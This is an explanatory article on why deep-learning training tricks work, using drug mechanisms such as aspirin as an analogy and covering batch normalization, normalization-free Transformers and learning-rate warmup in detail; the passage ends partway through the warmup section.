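# Unexplained tricks in deep learning and how designs found by AI compare

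## What does it mean to use a training method without understanding it?

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning behind modern image recognition, translation and chatbots. Its practitioners train large neural networks on data by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the network's outputs become useful. Over the decades they have collected methods that make training faster, steadier or more accurate, and they kept many of them simply because they worked. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about eventually explaining such methods, but they acknowledge that the ones in use were "discovered largely through trial and error rather than first principles".

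Practitioners often use the word "trick" for a change to a network or its training that people adopt because it improves results, before anyone has a tested explanation of why it works. Critics have called the whole field "alchemy". *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces that charge to the lack of adequate explanations for deep learning's successes, but adds that many core components rest on sound theory from statistics, approximation and optimization. To see which parts lack an explanation, one needs to know roughly what happens when a network trains.

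### How training works

Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021), in *Dive into Deep Learning*, a standard textbook, begin with a model that predicts the price of a house:

price = w_area · area + w_age · age + b

The weights w_area and w_age set how much each feature counts, and b sets the baseline. A unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum like this one, then applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Many units side by side make a layer. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and "deep" refers to this stacking. Without the nonlinear function, the whole stack would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, however many layers it had.

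Training usually starts from random weights, so the first predictions are worthless. The loss, L, is one number that measures how wrong they are. For house prices the usual choice is the squared error, ½(ŷ − y)², averaged over the examples, where ŷ is the predicted price and y the real one. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. To lower the loss, the training program moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

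w ← w − η∇L

Here w stands for all the weights together. The learning rate η (eta) is a small positive number that sets the step size.

A network with a single weight w shows why the learning rate η must be chosen carefully. Suppose the loss is L = w², so the gradient is 2w. Starting from w = 1 with η = 0.1, the weight goes to 0.8, then 0.64, and keeps approaching the minimum at zero. With η = 1.1, it goes to −1.2, then 1.44, and gets further from the minimum at every step. For this loss, it is easy to work out that η must be below 1. No such simple formula exists for a network with a billion weights, and people commonly find a good learning rate by trying several.

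Computing the gradient over the whole dataset before every step would be slow, and using one example at a time wastes the hardware. The compromise is a batch, a small random sample of examples used to compute the gradient for one step. Zhang and colleagues suggest starting with between 32 and 256 examples. Because the sample is random, the gradient is only an estimate, and two runs of the same code with different random draws end with different weights and usually slightly different scores. Anyone who claims that a change improved a network has to show that the gain is larger than this variation between runs.

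The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into steps. The plain version above, applied to batches, is called stochastic gradient descent. Adam, a popular alternative, in effect gives each weight its own step size. It keeps two running averages for each weight: m, the average of its recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. It then moves the weight by roughly η · m/√v, with a small correction because both averages start at zero. If a weight's gradient stays the same from step to step, m/√v is close to plus or minus one, so the step is about η whether the gradient is huge or tiny.

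Hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, batch size and number of layers, are settings that someone has to choose and that the update rule does not change. The hyperparameters, architecture, data, optimizer and any schedules make up the training recipe, the full set of choices that produces a trained model.

A network overfits when it does well on its training data and badly on new examples. Zhang and colleagues compare training loss to a student's marks on practice exams, because a student who memorizes the practice questions can still fail the real exam. Practitioners therefore hold back a test set that the network never trains on, and they often keep a separate validation set for choosing hyperparameters. A trick can make the training loss fall faster or improve performance on new data, and an explanation of one effect may not explain the other.

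### Four things one can know about a method

People who say they don't understand a training method may mean that they don't know its description, the evidence for it, its scope or its mechanism. Drug labels are a useful comparison. The US rule on their layout, eCFR's *Requirements on content and format of labeling* (eCFR is the online edition of US federal regulations), requires separate headings that correspond fairly well to these four.

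| Kind of knowledge | Question about a training method | Nearest headings on a US drug label |
|---|---|---|
| Description | What does it do, step by step? | Description; Dosage and Administration |
| Evidence | Does it work, and how good are the measurements? | Clinical Studies |
| Scope | Where does it stop working? | Indications and Usage; Contraindications |
| Mechanism | Why does it work? | Mechanism of Action |

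Aspirin shows that a treatment's description, evidence and scope can be known long before its mechanism. *The mechanism of action of aspirin* (Vane and Botting, 2003) recounts how Felix Hoffman, a chemist at Bayer, made the compound in 1897. An early patient was Hoffman's father, who could no longer take the older salicylic acid for his arthritis without vomiting, and a clinical trial later confirmed the benefit. By 1970 doctors knew the drug's chemical structure and had plenty of evidence that it worked. They also knew a fair amount about its scope. Aspirin eased mild and moderate pain, such as arthritis and some headaches, but not severe pain, and in laboratory animals it did nothing against the brief pain of a pinched tail. Its mechanism was not discovered until 1971, 74 years after Hoffman made the compound.

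Medicine openly uses drugs that nobody fully understands. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* notes that a drug can be approved in the United States without a known mechanism if it is safe and shows some efficacy. Its example is the diabetes drug metformin, whose mechanism remains unclear in many respects. For certain older drugs, eCFR requires the label to state that the mode of action is unknown if that is the case. Lithium has been used in psychiatry since 1949 and is now the first choice for preventing relapses in bipolar disorder, but according to *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action*, nobody has fully worked out how it helps.

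The parallel between drugs and training methods is imperfect, because drug trials follow rules that regulators enforce, whereas the evidence for a trick may be a better score on one benchmark. But the comparison shows that people can know useful things about a method without knowing its mechanism. Someone with a precise description of a method, solid evidence that it works and a clear idea of when it works can use it sensibly, and may be better off than someone who has only a persuasive story about the mechanism.

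### What makes a mechanism tested

Persuasive explanations are easy to find. Before 1971, biochemists had found that aspirin and its relatives interfere with several enzymes, and each of these effects had at some point been proposed as the reason the drugs work. Vane and Botting describe three problems with most of these explanations. Blocking the enzymes took more of the drug, sometimes far more, than patients typically had in their blood. How well a drug blocked a given enzyme did not reliably match how well it reduced inflammation. And nobody could convincingly explain why blocking any of these enzymes should bring down a fever.

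John Vane also began with a guess, that aspirin stops tissue from making prostaglandins, which contribute to inflammation, pain and fever. But he then tested it. He took an extract of broken guinea-pig lung cells, added the fatty acid from which cells make prostaglandins, and varied the dose of aspirin and of two related drugs. With all three, the more drug he added, the less prostaglandin appeared. A steroid, an antihistamine and morphine, which act in other ways, had little or no effect. Other researchers soon found the same blocking effect in dog spleens and in the platelets of three people who had swallowed aspirin, and later work showed that the concentrations needed matched those in patients' blood. Vane was telling his own story in 2003, but the Nobel Assembly's *Press release* (1982) gives the same account of the discovery.

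A tested mechanism lets us predict the result of an intervention. If the supposed cause is real, increasing or decreasing it should change the outcome by a predictable amount, and treatments that leave the cause unchanged should not have the same effect.

An explanation of why a trick works should also survive a test that interferes with the supposed cause. In machine learning, removing or replacing one component to measure what it contributes is called ablation. Researchers usually ablate the trick itself, training the network with and without it and comparing scores. This gives evidence that the trick helps, but not of why. To test the claim that a method M improves the result by changing some quantity C inside the network, researchers need a different ablation, in which they keep M and disturb C directly. If the improvement disappears, the claim has passed a serious test, provided that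 the disturbance did no other damage. If the improvement stays, C did not produce it. Researchers ran this kind of test on the first explanation for batch normalization, a trick that rescales the values inside a network.

The explanation of how aspirin works has been tested in a similar way, with mixed results. Aspirin blocks an enzyme called COX-1, which makes prostaglandins in most tissues. According to the textbook account, this prevents clots because platelets clump less, and causes ulcers because the stomach loses the prostaglandins that protect it from acid. *Platelet activation, aspirin, and cancer* reports that in mice bred without COX-1, levels of prostaglandins and related substances fell by 99 percent in most tissues and platelets clumped poorly, as the account predicts. But the mice did not develop stomach ulcers, and they had not made up for the loss by producing more of the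 sister enzyme, COX-2. This does not disprove the explanation of ulcers, because an animal that never had an enzyme differs from a patient who suddenly loses its effect, but it does show that evidence for a mechanism can be stronger for one of its supposed effects than for another.

Finally, a tested mechanism helps predict where a method should fail. Prostaglandins and their relatives can have opposite effects, because platelets make a substance that promotes clotting while blood vessels make one that prevents it. If aspirin blocks both, it should protect against clots less well than a drug that acts only on platelets. *Profiling the eicosanoid networks that underlie the anti- and pro-thrombotic effects* tests this idea. It uses chemical profiles of mice lacking the enzyme COX-1 only in their platelets to predict that they would be protected from clots. It also predicts that losing the enzyme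 elsewhere in the body, or blocking it there with aspirin, would work against that protection. Experiments confirmed both predictions. Doctors can find a drug's limits by trial and error, one patient group at a time, but a sound mechanism can help them predict limits they haven't yet encountered.

Simon and colleagues similarly ask that any theory of deep learning make numerical predictions that simple experiments can check and come with a plain statement of where it stops applying.

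### Open equations, missing reasons

Vane could not watch prostaglandins form, so he had to estimate their amount from the response of living tissue. A deep learning researcher should have a much easier time. Simon and colleagues list the ingredients of a training setup as architecture, data, task and learning rule, all of which are in files the researcher can open. A program can record every weight, intermediate value and gradient at every step. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden", they write, so the obstacle to a theory is complexity.

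Complexity here means that the parts interact. Changing the weights in one layer alters the inputs to all the layers above it, which alters their gradients and therefore the next update to the whole network. The effects are nonlinear and depend on the hyperparameters in subtle ways, and the data have no simple summary. A trick that changes one line of code can therefore shift many measurable quantities at once, any of which might explain a higher score. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* describes the same difficulty as a problem of attribution, because researchers often cannot tell whether a behaviour comes from individual neurons, interactions between layers, the course of optimization, the training data or some mixture.

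Listing the multiplications and additions a network performed, in order, explains any result it produces, but only for that network. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) grants that such an explanation is perfect in one sense, since it predicts the outcome exactly. But it does not help explain the next network, which is why the paper separates ad hoc accounts like this from broad theories that also apply to other networks.

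Understanding the code that trains a neural network is different from understanding the trained network. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects. "We undeniably understand these lines of code", they write. But they add that training produces millions of weights, and nobody can say how the network uses them to distinguish a cat from a dog. They suspect that no short explanation exists. Three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, a game with 255,168 possible matches, but nobody has managed to reduce Go to a short set of rules.

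A student can read the code for a training method, run it and adapt it to a new problem, and Lillicrap and Kording are right that this gives real leverage. But that doesn't mean anyone knows why a particular line is there. Someone may have added it after a run crashed or because it raised a score, and the code works equally well whether or not they could have justified the choice. Unexplained tricks belong to this short, readable part of deep learning, where the code describes the method completely but why it works may still be unknown.

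AI systems now find deep learning methods too. An AI-found design is an architecture, an algorithm or a change to a training recipe that an AI system mainly proposed and selected. People already use methods without knowing the mechanism behind them, so that alone does not distinguish AI-found designs from human ones. But the two could differ in any of the four kinds of knowledge: whether people can still follow the description, how far they can trust evidence that the system gathered in its own search, whether anyone works out the method's scope, and whether a tested mechanism comes sooner than it did for human tricks, later, or never.

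## Why does batch normalization work?

Batch normalization rescales the values inside a neural network during training. Ioffe and Szegedy introduced the method at Google in *Batch Normalization* (2015) and proposed an explanation for why it made training so much faster. Within three years most deep learning models used it by default. In 2018 three groups of researchers questioned the explanation, and each offered a different one.

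### The algorithm

Batch normalization treats each unit separately. Take one unit and a batch of m examples, and let x₁, …, xₘ be the unit's weighted sums for those examples, before the nonlinear function. The method then has four steps:

1. Compute the batch mean: μ = (x₁ + … + xₘ) / m.
2. Compute the batch variance, the average squared distance from the mean: σ² = ((x₁ − μ)² + … + (xₘ − μ)²) / m.
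3. Normalize each value: x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
4. Scale and shift the result: yᵢ = γx̂ᵢ + β. The network learns γ and β by gradient descent, just as it learns its weights.

Suppose a batch of four examples gives the values 3, 9, 11 and 17. Their mean is 10. The squared distances from the mean are 49, 1, 1 and 49, so the variance is 25 and its square root, the standard deviation, is 5. Ignoring ε, the normalized values are −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. With γ = 2 and β = 1, the unit passes on −1.8, 0.6, 1.4 and 3.8. With γ = 5 and β = 10, it would pass on the original four numbers. Ioffe and Szegedy added the fourth step so that the network could undo the normalization if that was best.

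If all the weights feeding this unit doubled, its values would become 6, 18, 22 and 34. The mean would be 20 and the standard deviation 10, so the normalized values would not change. The output therefore depends only on the direction of the unit's weight vector (the list of weights feeding it), not its length. Ioffe and Szegedy also showed that doubling the weights halves their gradient, which keeps large weights from growing quickly.

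The result for one example depends on the rest of the batch. If the fourth value were 37 instead of 17, the first example's normalized value would move from −1.4 to about −0.92, even though the first example itself had not changed. Ioffe and Szegedy found that this dependence on randomly chosen examples reduced overfitting, but it can also do harm, especially in small batches.

A trained network's output for one input should not depend on the other inputs in the batch. The network therefore keeps running averages of the batch means and variances during training, then uses their final values in place of μ and σ². In the code example in *BatchNorm ten years on* (2025), a blog post, each new running average is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the latest batch's value. For example, a running mean of 8 and a batch mean of 10 would give 8.2. Once the averages are fixed, batch normalization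 takes only one multiplication and one addition per value.

In early experiments, Ioffe and Szegedy computed the mean and variance outside the gradient step, and training diverged. Suppose a layer adds a learned constant b to its values, and normalization then subtracts the mean. If the gradient is computed without accounting for the subtraction, the optimizer may increase b to lower the loss. The subtraction cancels the increase, so the loss doesn't change and b keeps growing. Ioffe and Szegedy solved this by including the mean and variance in the function that gradient descent differentiates.

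### What it achieved in 2015

Ioffe and Szegedy tested the method on Inception, Google's image classifier, using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Network | Starting learning rate | Steps to 72.2% accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 0.0015 | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| Inception with batch normalization | 0.0015 | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| The same, with other changes and a higher rate | 0.0075 | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
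| The same, with a still higher rate | 0.045 | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

The 14-fold reduction in steps reported in the paper's summary comes from the third row. Normalization alone reduced the number of steps by a factor of about 2.3. For the larger gain, Ioffe and Szegedy also raised the learning rate fivefold and made six more changes, including removing another method against overfitting, shuffling the training images more thoroughly and distorting them less. Without normalization, Inception could not use the higher learning rate because its weights grew too large for the computer to store.

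Ioffe and Szegedy averaged the predictions of six batch-normalized networks and reached a test error of 4.82 percent, compared with the previous best of 4.94 percent. An answer counted as wrong only if the correct label was missing from the top five guesses. Batch normalization also made it possible to use an older kind of unit, the sigmoid, which squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1 and whose output barely changes when the input is large. Inception with sigmoid units did no better than chance until batch normalization was added, which raised its accuracy to 69.8 percent.

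### Internal covariate shift

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs to a learning system, as when someone trains a house-price model in one city and uses it in another. Ioffe and Szegedy applied the idea to individual layers of a network. Every update to the lower layers changes the inputs to the layers above, which have to keep adjusting as they learn. They defined internal covariate shift as the change in the distribution of a network's internal values caused by changes in its weights during training. Batch normalization holds the mean and variance of these values steady, so it should reduce the shift and speed up learning.

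Their direct evidence came from a small network that recognized handwritten digits. They tracked the inputs to one typical unit in the last hidden layer and found that the distribution shifted considerably in the ordinary network and much less in the normalized one, which was also more accurate. Batch normalization therefore appeared to steady the distribution, but to test whether this caused the higher accuracy, someone had to disturb the distribution while keeping batch normalization.

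*How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2018) tested whether batch normalization helps by keeping the inputs to each layer stable. The researchers trained three versions of VGG, a standard image network, on a dataset of small photographs called CIFAR-10. One version had no normalization, one had batch normalization, and one had batch normalization followed by random noise. The noise shifted and stretched the normalized values, and its distribution changed at every step, so later layers received even less stable inputs than in the network without normalization. If stable inputs were the source of the benefit, the noise should have destroyed it. But the noisy network trained almost as well as the ordinary batch-normalized one, and much better than the one without normalization. When the researchers added the same amount of noise to the unnormalized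 network, it did not train at all.

The original explanation could still hold if the mean and variance are the wrong things to measure, and what matters is whether changes in the lower layers disrupt learning in the higher ones. Santurkar and colleagues tested this version too. They computed the gradient G of the loss with respect to a layer's weights, updated the layers below while keeping this layer's weights fixed, and then computed its gradient again on the same batch to get G′. The size of the difference, ‖G − G′‖, measures how much the update to the lower layers changes this layer's gradient.

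Suppose a network with two weights predicts w₁w₂, the right answer is 1, and the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². With w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1, the gradient for w₂ is (0.5 − 1) × 0.5 = −0.25. The gradient for w₁ is −0.5, so a step with learning rate 0.2 raises w₁ to 0.6. This changes the gradient for w₂ to (0.6 − 1) × 0.6 = −0.24, a shift of 0.01.

By this measure, the networks with batch normalization had about as much internal covariate shift as those without it, and often more. The difference was largest in a 25-layer network without nonlinear functions, a simplified model that researchers use because it is easier to analyze. This network had almost no shift throughout training when it was not normalized. With normalization, G and G′ were nearly unrelated, but the network learned far better.

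These experiments rule out two precise versions of the explanation, at least for the networks that Santurkar and colleagues trained. They cannot rule out every version, because the original definition did not say which change in the distribution matters or how to measure it. Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018) complained in *Understanding Batch Normalization* that with a concept this vague, "falsifying becomes hard". They argued that internal covariate shift is not needed to explain why batch normalization works, though they did not deny that it exists. They pointed to an initialization scheme by Mishkin and Matas that normalizes every layer once, at the start of training. The scheme does nothing about later shifts, but networks that use it perform only a little worse than networks with batch normalization.

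### A smoother loss

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalization makes the loss landscape smoother. In this landscape, the height is the loss and each weight has its own horizontal direction. The gradient gives the slope only at the current point, so a large step is safe only if the slope stays similar along the way. They argued that a smoother landscape lets the optimizer take larger steps without running into a sudden cliff or plateau.

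To measure this, they stopped at points during training, moved various distances along the gradient and recorded how the loss and the gradient changed. Early in training, the gradient changed almost a hundred times less in the network with batch normalization. They also proved an inequality for a single normalized unit. Let g₁, …, gₘ be the gradients of the loss with respect to the unit's values for the m examples, without normalization. Then adding normalization gives gradients whose squared length is at most

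(γ²/σ²) × [Σgᵢ² − (Σgᵢ)²/m − (Σgᵢx̂ᵢ)²/m]

The first subtraction removes the part of the gradient that would move all m values up or down together. The second removes the part that would spread them out or squeeze them together. Normalization cancels both movements, so neither can affect the loss. The factor γ²/σ² reduces the gradient further when σ is larger than γ, and Santurkar and colleagues found that σ tends to be large in practice.

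Santurkar and colleagues also tried subtracting the mean and dividing by other measures of size, such as the average absolute value or the largest value in the batch. These methods smoothed the loss about as much as batch normalization and performed about as well. In the 25-layer linear network, dividing by the average absolute value performed better. But these methods made the input distributions less stable than in networks without normalization, which is more evidence against the original explanation. Santurkar and colleagues suggested that the success of batch normalization might be "somewhat serendipitous".

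Three years later, *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen et al., 2021) challenged their own explanation. The paper studied sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. With a single weight and the loss ½aw², the curvature is a, and each step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηa. The weight approaches the minimum only if a is below 2/η. (The earlier example, L = w², has a = 2, which is why its learning rate had to stay below 1.) Cohen and colleagues found that in neural networks the sharpness typically rises during training until it reaches 2/η and then hovers there. The loss then jumps up and down but keeps falling over longer periods, even though the sharpness is no longer below the limit. They call this the edge of stability.

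Sharpness settled at the same limit, 2/η, in networks with and without batch normalization, so at a given learning rate η, batch normalization did not make the path through the landscape less sharp. Cohen and colleagues then measured how much the gradient changed over each training step, which Santurkar and colleagues had called effective smoothness. This also settled at 2/η in both kinds of network.

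Cohen and colleagues also reexamined the 2018 evidence. In the VGG experiment, the learning rate η was 0.1, and the measured value was around 20 with or without batch normalization, matching the expected 2/η. Batch normalization made the value steadier but no lower. For the linear network, Santurkar and colleagues had found a large difference when they measured the gradient over a distance 30 times longer than a training step. When Cohen and colleagues repeated the measurement over the length of one step, the difference disappeared.

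Part of the smoothness account could still be right. The loss of a normalized network may well be smoother at distances beyond the current step, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that this could be why it tolerates larger steps. But if training moves toward the edge of stability anyway, the curvature measured during training mostly reflects the chosen learning rate. These experiments are also limited because they computed each gradient on the full training set. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) cites several studies in which the batch size also affects the curvature when training uses small random batches.

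### Larger learning rates

Bjorck and colleagues offered a simpler explanation, that batch normalization helps mainly by allowing a higher learning rate. They trained a 110-layer image network on CIFAR-10. With batch normalization, it could use a learning rate of 0.1 and finished in 165 passes through the data. Without it, they had to lower the rate to 0.0001, and training took roughly 2,400 passes and ended with lower accuracy.

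They then trained the normalized network at a learning rate of 0.0001 as well, and it was no longer more accurate on test images than the network without normalization. At a rate of 0.003, its accuracy fell in between. Each curve is an average of five runs, so one lucky run probably doesn't explain the results.

Bjorck and colleagues studied why unnormalized networks fail at high learning rates by taking the update that made the loss diverge and applying it a little at a time. The values in the higher layers grew to many times those in the lower ones, because each layer amplified the output of the one below and the effect compounded across a hundred layers. Batch normalization prevents this buildup by resetting the scale at each layer. When the researchers updated the mean and variance only at every other batch, the network could no longer train at high learning rates.

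Before any training, the unnormalized network's random starting weights made the values grow almost exponentially with depth, and the network predicted the same category for nearly every image. Almost every example in the batch then pushed the weights in the same direction to correct that bias, so the combined gradient was huge. In the normalized network, the examples pushed in different directions and largely cancelled out. Bjorck and colleagues also tried a network with only one batch normalization layer, at the end. It could use a learning rate of 0.03 and got about two-thirds of the full improvement in accuracy, even though none of the earlier layers had normalized inputs.

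The paper also gives a reason why a high learning rate improves accuracy on new images. A larger learning rate magnifies the noise that random batches add to each step. Many researchers believe this noise keeps training out of narrow valleys in the loss, where networks tend to do worse on new data. This explanation relies more on other people's work than on the paper's own experiments.

Higher learning rates explain only part of the benefit. In Ioffe and Szegedy's experiments, batch normalization more than doubled training speed with the learning rate unchanged, but it raised final accuracy by only half a percentage point. Cohen and colleagues trained VGG at a fixed learning rate of 0.16 until it fit the training data almost perfectly, which took 329 steps with batch normalization and 1,782 without. These results suggest that higher learning rates account for most of the gain in accuracy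 but not all of the gain in speed.

### Length and direction

A third explanation starts from the doubling example. Since batch normalization makes the output independent of the length of a unit's weight vector, the learned scale γ has to do the job that the length did before. In effect, training now adjusts direction and length separately. Kohler, Daneshmand and colleagues (2018), in *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization*, write the weights that a normalized unit actually applies as

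w̃ = g · w / √(wᵀSw)

where w supplies only the direction, g (the same quantity as γ) sets the length, and the matrix S describes how the inputs vary together.

They proved that separating direction from length can make gradient descent faster. Their main example is a single unit that learns to sort inputs into two classes. If the inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, all the points where the gradient is zero lie on one line through the origin, for a broad class of loss functions. So there is one best direction, and finding it is easier than finding direction and length together. With normalization, the remaining error shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step. The known guarantee for ordinary gradient descent is much weaker. As an illustration, an error that halves at every step falls to about a millionth of its starting value after 20 steps, while one that falls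 like 1/t, where t is the number of steps, is still a twentieth of its starting value.

Kohler and colleagues extended the result to networks with several layers, again for Gaussian inputs. The proofs also use population averages instead of batch averages, omit mean subtraction in the network case, and adapt the step size during training. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, but their experiments on real datasets agreed with the theory. They found no speedup of this kind for simple linear regression, so the benefit depends on the problem.

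Like Santurkar and colleagues, Kohler and colleagues rejected internal covariate shift as the explanation, noting Lipton and Steinhardt's objection that nobody had rigorously shown it to be the cause. But they also criticized the smoothness account, whose theorems hold γ and β fixed, although networks learn them, and describe the curvature in only one direction at a time. They argued that a smoother loss could at best speed up training by a constant factor, without changing how the error shrinks in the long run.

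These explanations overlap a good deal. Separating the length of a weight vector from its direction keeps large weights from producing large gradients, which helps explain why a network can train at a high learning rate. A loss that stays smooth over long distances would also allow larger steps. One way to find out which effect is essential is to build networks with only some of these properties.

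### Networks without normalization

Researchers have tried for years to train deep networks without normalization. By 2021 Andrew Brock and colleagues had succeeded with strong image networks, using careful starting weights, normalized weights and limits on gradient size. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, generally used a relative of batch normalization called layer normalization. It computes the mean and variance over the features of one token (a word fragment or a patch of an image), so the result does not depend on the rest of the batch.

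Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, plotted the outputs of trained layer normalization layers against their inputs. In deeper layers the points formed an S-shaped curve, much like the function tanh, which is nearly straight around zero and levels off at −1 and 1. About 99 percent of the values lay on the straight part, and the layer squeezed the few extreme values toward the rest. So the researchers replaced each normalization layer with

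DyT(x) = γ · tanh(αx) + β

where the network learns the single number α. The name is short for Dynamic Tanh. It computes no means or variances.

Networks with this replacement did about as well as the originals. On ImageNet, a standard vision Transformer scored 82.5 percent with DyT and 82.3 percent with layer normalization. Zhu and colleagues also trained language models in the style of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and their training losses were within 0.01 of those of the normalized versions. For the language models, the researchers had to tune the starting value of α and add one more learned scaling factor near the input.

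When Zhu and colleagues removed tanh from DyT but kept α, training diverged. Replacing tanh with other functions that limit extreme values also worked, though slightly less well. When they kept tanh but removed α, accuracy fell from 82.5 to 81.1 percent. During training, α closely followed one divided by the standard deviation of the inputs, so the network had learned roughly the scaling that a normalization layer calculates. Limiting extreme values seems essential in these networks, and adjusting the scale is useful.

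That fits well with Bjorck and colleagues' finding that normalization stops values from growing out of control. It fits less well with the idea that separating the weights' length from their direction is essential, because doubling the weights before a DyT layer changes its output, at least until α adapts.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, tested more systematically what such a function needs. They started from functions that worked and broke one property at a time:

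- The output should be centered near zero. Shifting the function by 2 in any direction made training fail.
- It should stay within bounds, or at least not grow too fast. A straight line failed to train, but the same line cut off at −1 and 1 reached 82.2 percent, almost equal to layer normalization.
- It should respond to small inputs. Accuracy fell as the researchers made the function flat around zero, and training failed when the flat region ran from −3 to 3.
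- It should only rise or only fall. Functions that went up and then down trained, but lost one to two percentage points.

They then compared many functions with these properties and chose erf, another S-shaped curve, with a learned shift. Their version, Derf, scored 82.8 percent on the vision Transformer. They picked it from more than a dozen candidates using the same benchmark, so some of its lead could be random variation that happened to favor it. The results on tasks outside the search are better evidence. Derf beat normalization by 0.4 to 0.5 points in DNA classification and by a small margin in speech, and it tied with normalization in a small language model.

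Normalization and its replacements may not help for the same reason. Derf networks fit their training data slightly worse than normalized networks, even where they did better on new data. Chen and colleagues suggest that a fixed function limits overfitting because it cannot adapt to the values passing through it. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) similarly treats bounding values as a way to limit overfitting, but says the effect depends on the training conditions.

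Imitating layer normalization more closely also does not necessarily give better results. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives a function that is closer than tanh to layer normalization in how it handles extreme values. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, a function of this type scored 82.3 percent, below both tanh and erf.

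Recent work suggests that different normalization layers do different jobs. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) distinguishes the layers inside the network from the final one, which it treats as an anchor for the scale of the output. This is similar to the network with one normalization layer at the end, which got most of the benefit. Some recent designs keep more normalization than they seem to. *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (2026) tests a 330-million-parameter language model with no learnable normalization layers, but the model still has several normalizations without learned parameters.

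All these Transformer results are indirect evidence about batch normalization. When Zhu and colleagues replaced batch normalization with DyT in image networks, accuracy fell from 76.2 to 68.9 percent in ResNet-50 and from 72.7 to 71.0 percent in VGG19. They kept the original training settings, so tuning might close some of the gap. Still, limiting extreme values does not fully replace batch normalization in those networks.

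### What people know now

In July 2025 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) gave its Test of Time Award to Ioffe and Szegedy's 2015 paper. According to *BatchNorm ten years on*, Ioffe's talk covered later research for and against the proposed explanations of why batch normalization works. Ioffe also recalled that batch normalization cut Inception's training time from thirty days to fifteen, and that higher learning rates then cut it to three. Some researchers still draw on the original explanation, that batch normalization reduces internal covariate shift. In 2025 Chen and colleagues suggested that centering values around zero could reduce this shift.

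| Kind of knowledge | What people know | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Every step, in training and in use | Nothing important |
| Evidence | Several groups have measured faster training and better accuracy in image networks | How much of the gain would remain if every alternative received equally careful tuning |
| Scope | It works well in deep image networks with reasonably large batches; Transformers do well with layer normalization or with bounded functions | Which networks need it, and why simple replacements fail in some of them |
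| Mechanism | It stops values from growing with depth, which permits higher learning rates; stable input distributions are not the cause under either definition tested | Why it speeds up training even at the same learning rate, and how much the separation of length and direction contributes in real networks |

The mechanism is partly known. Bjorck and colleagues varied the learning rate, the depth and the number of normalization layers, and the results matched their account's predictions. But no account yet reliably predicts which networks can do without batch normalization. Zhu and colleagues found by experiment that DyT fell short in ResNet-50, and guessed afterwards that this was because such networks normalize after every layer of weights, while Transformers do so less often.

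## Why does training start with a small learning rate?

People who train large networks rarely use the full learning rate from the first step. They begin near zero and raise the rate over the first few hundred or thousand steps, which they call learning-rate warmup. Usually the rate rises in a straight line:

η_i = η · i/w, for steps i = 1, …, w

Here η is the peak rate and w is the number of warmup steps. *The Warmup Dilemma* (2025), a study of speech-to-text models, uses a peak of 0.0002 and 50,000 warmup steps, so the rate at step 10,000 is 0.00004. After warmup, the rate stays constant for a while or begins to fall. In that study, it falls in proportion to one over the square root of the step number, reaching half its peak at step 200,000.

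### How warmup became standard

An early example is in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), where He, Zhang and colleagues introduced networks in which each block adds its output to its input. Their shallower networks trained well on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.1, but the 110-layer version was slow to start, even with batch normalization. They trained it at 0.01 until the training error fell below 80 percent, which took about 400 steps, and then switched to 0.1. This warmup only saved time. According to a footnote, the network reached similar accuracy when it started at 0.1, but needed several passes through the data before it did better than chance.

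It mattered more when Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, tried to train an image network at Facebook in one hour instead of 29. They spread the work over 256 processors instead of 8, which meant using batches of 8,192 images instead of 256. They also multiplied the learning rate by 32, from 0.1 to 3.2. If the gradient barely changed over 32 small steps, one step 32 times as long, using all 32 batches at once, would end in almost the same place. But early in training the network changes quickly and this approximation fails. The researchers compared three ways to start:

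| Batch size | Start of training | Error on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | Rate of 0.1, no warmup | 23.60% ± 0.12 |
| 8,192 | Rate of 3.2 from the first step | 24.84% ± 0.37 |
| 8,192 | Rate of 0.1 for five passes through the data, then 3.2 | 25.88% ± 0.56 |
| 8,192 | Rate rising steadily from 0.1 to 3.2 over five passes | 23.74% ± 0.09 |

Each figure is the average of five runs. The gradual ramp nearly closed the gap with small batches. The sudden switch did worse than no warmup at all, because the error jumped when the learning rate did and never fully recovered. Without warmup, the error was also about two percentage points higher on the training images, so overfitting was probably not the problem. With batches well above 8,192, accuracy fell even with the gradual ramp.

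The same month, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the Transformer with this schedule:

rate = d^(−0.5) · min(step^(−0.5), step · w^(−1.5))

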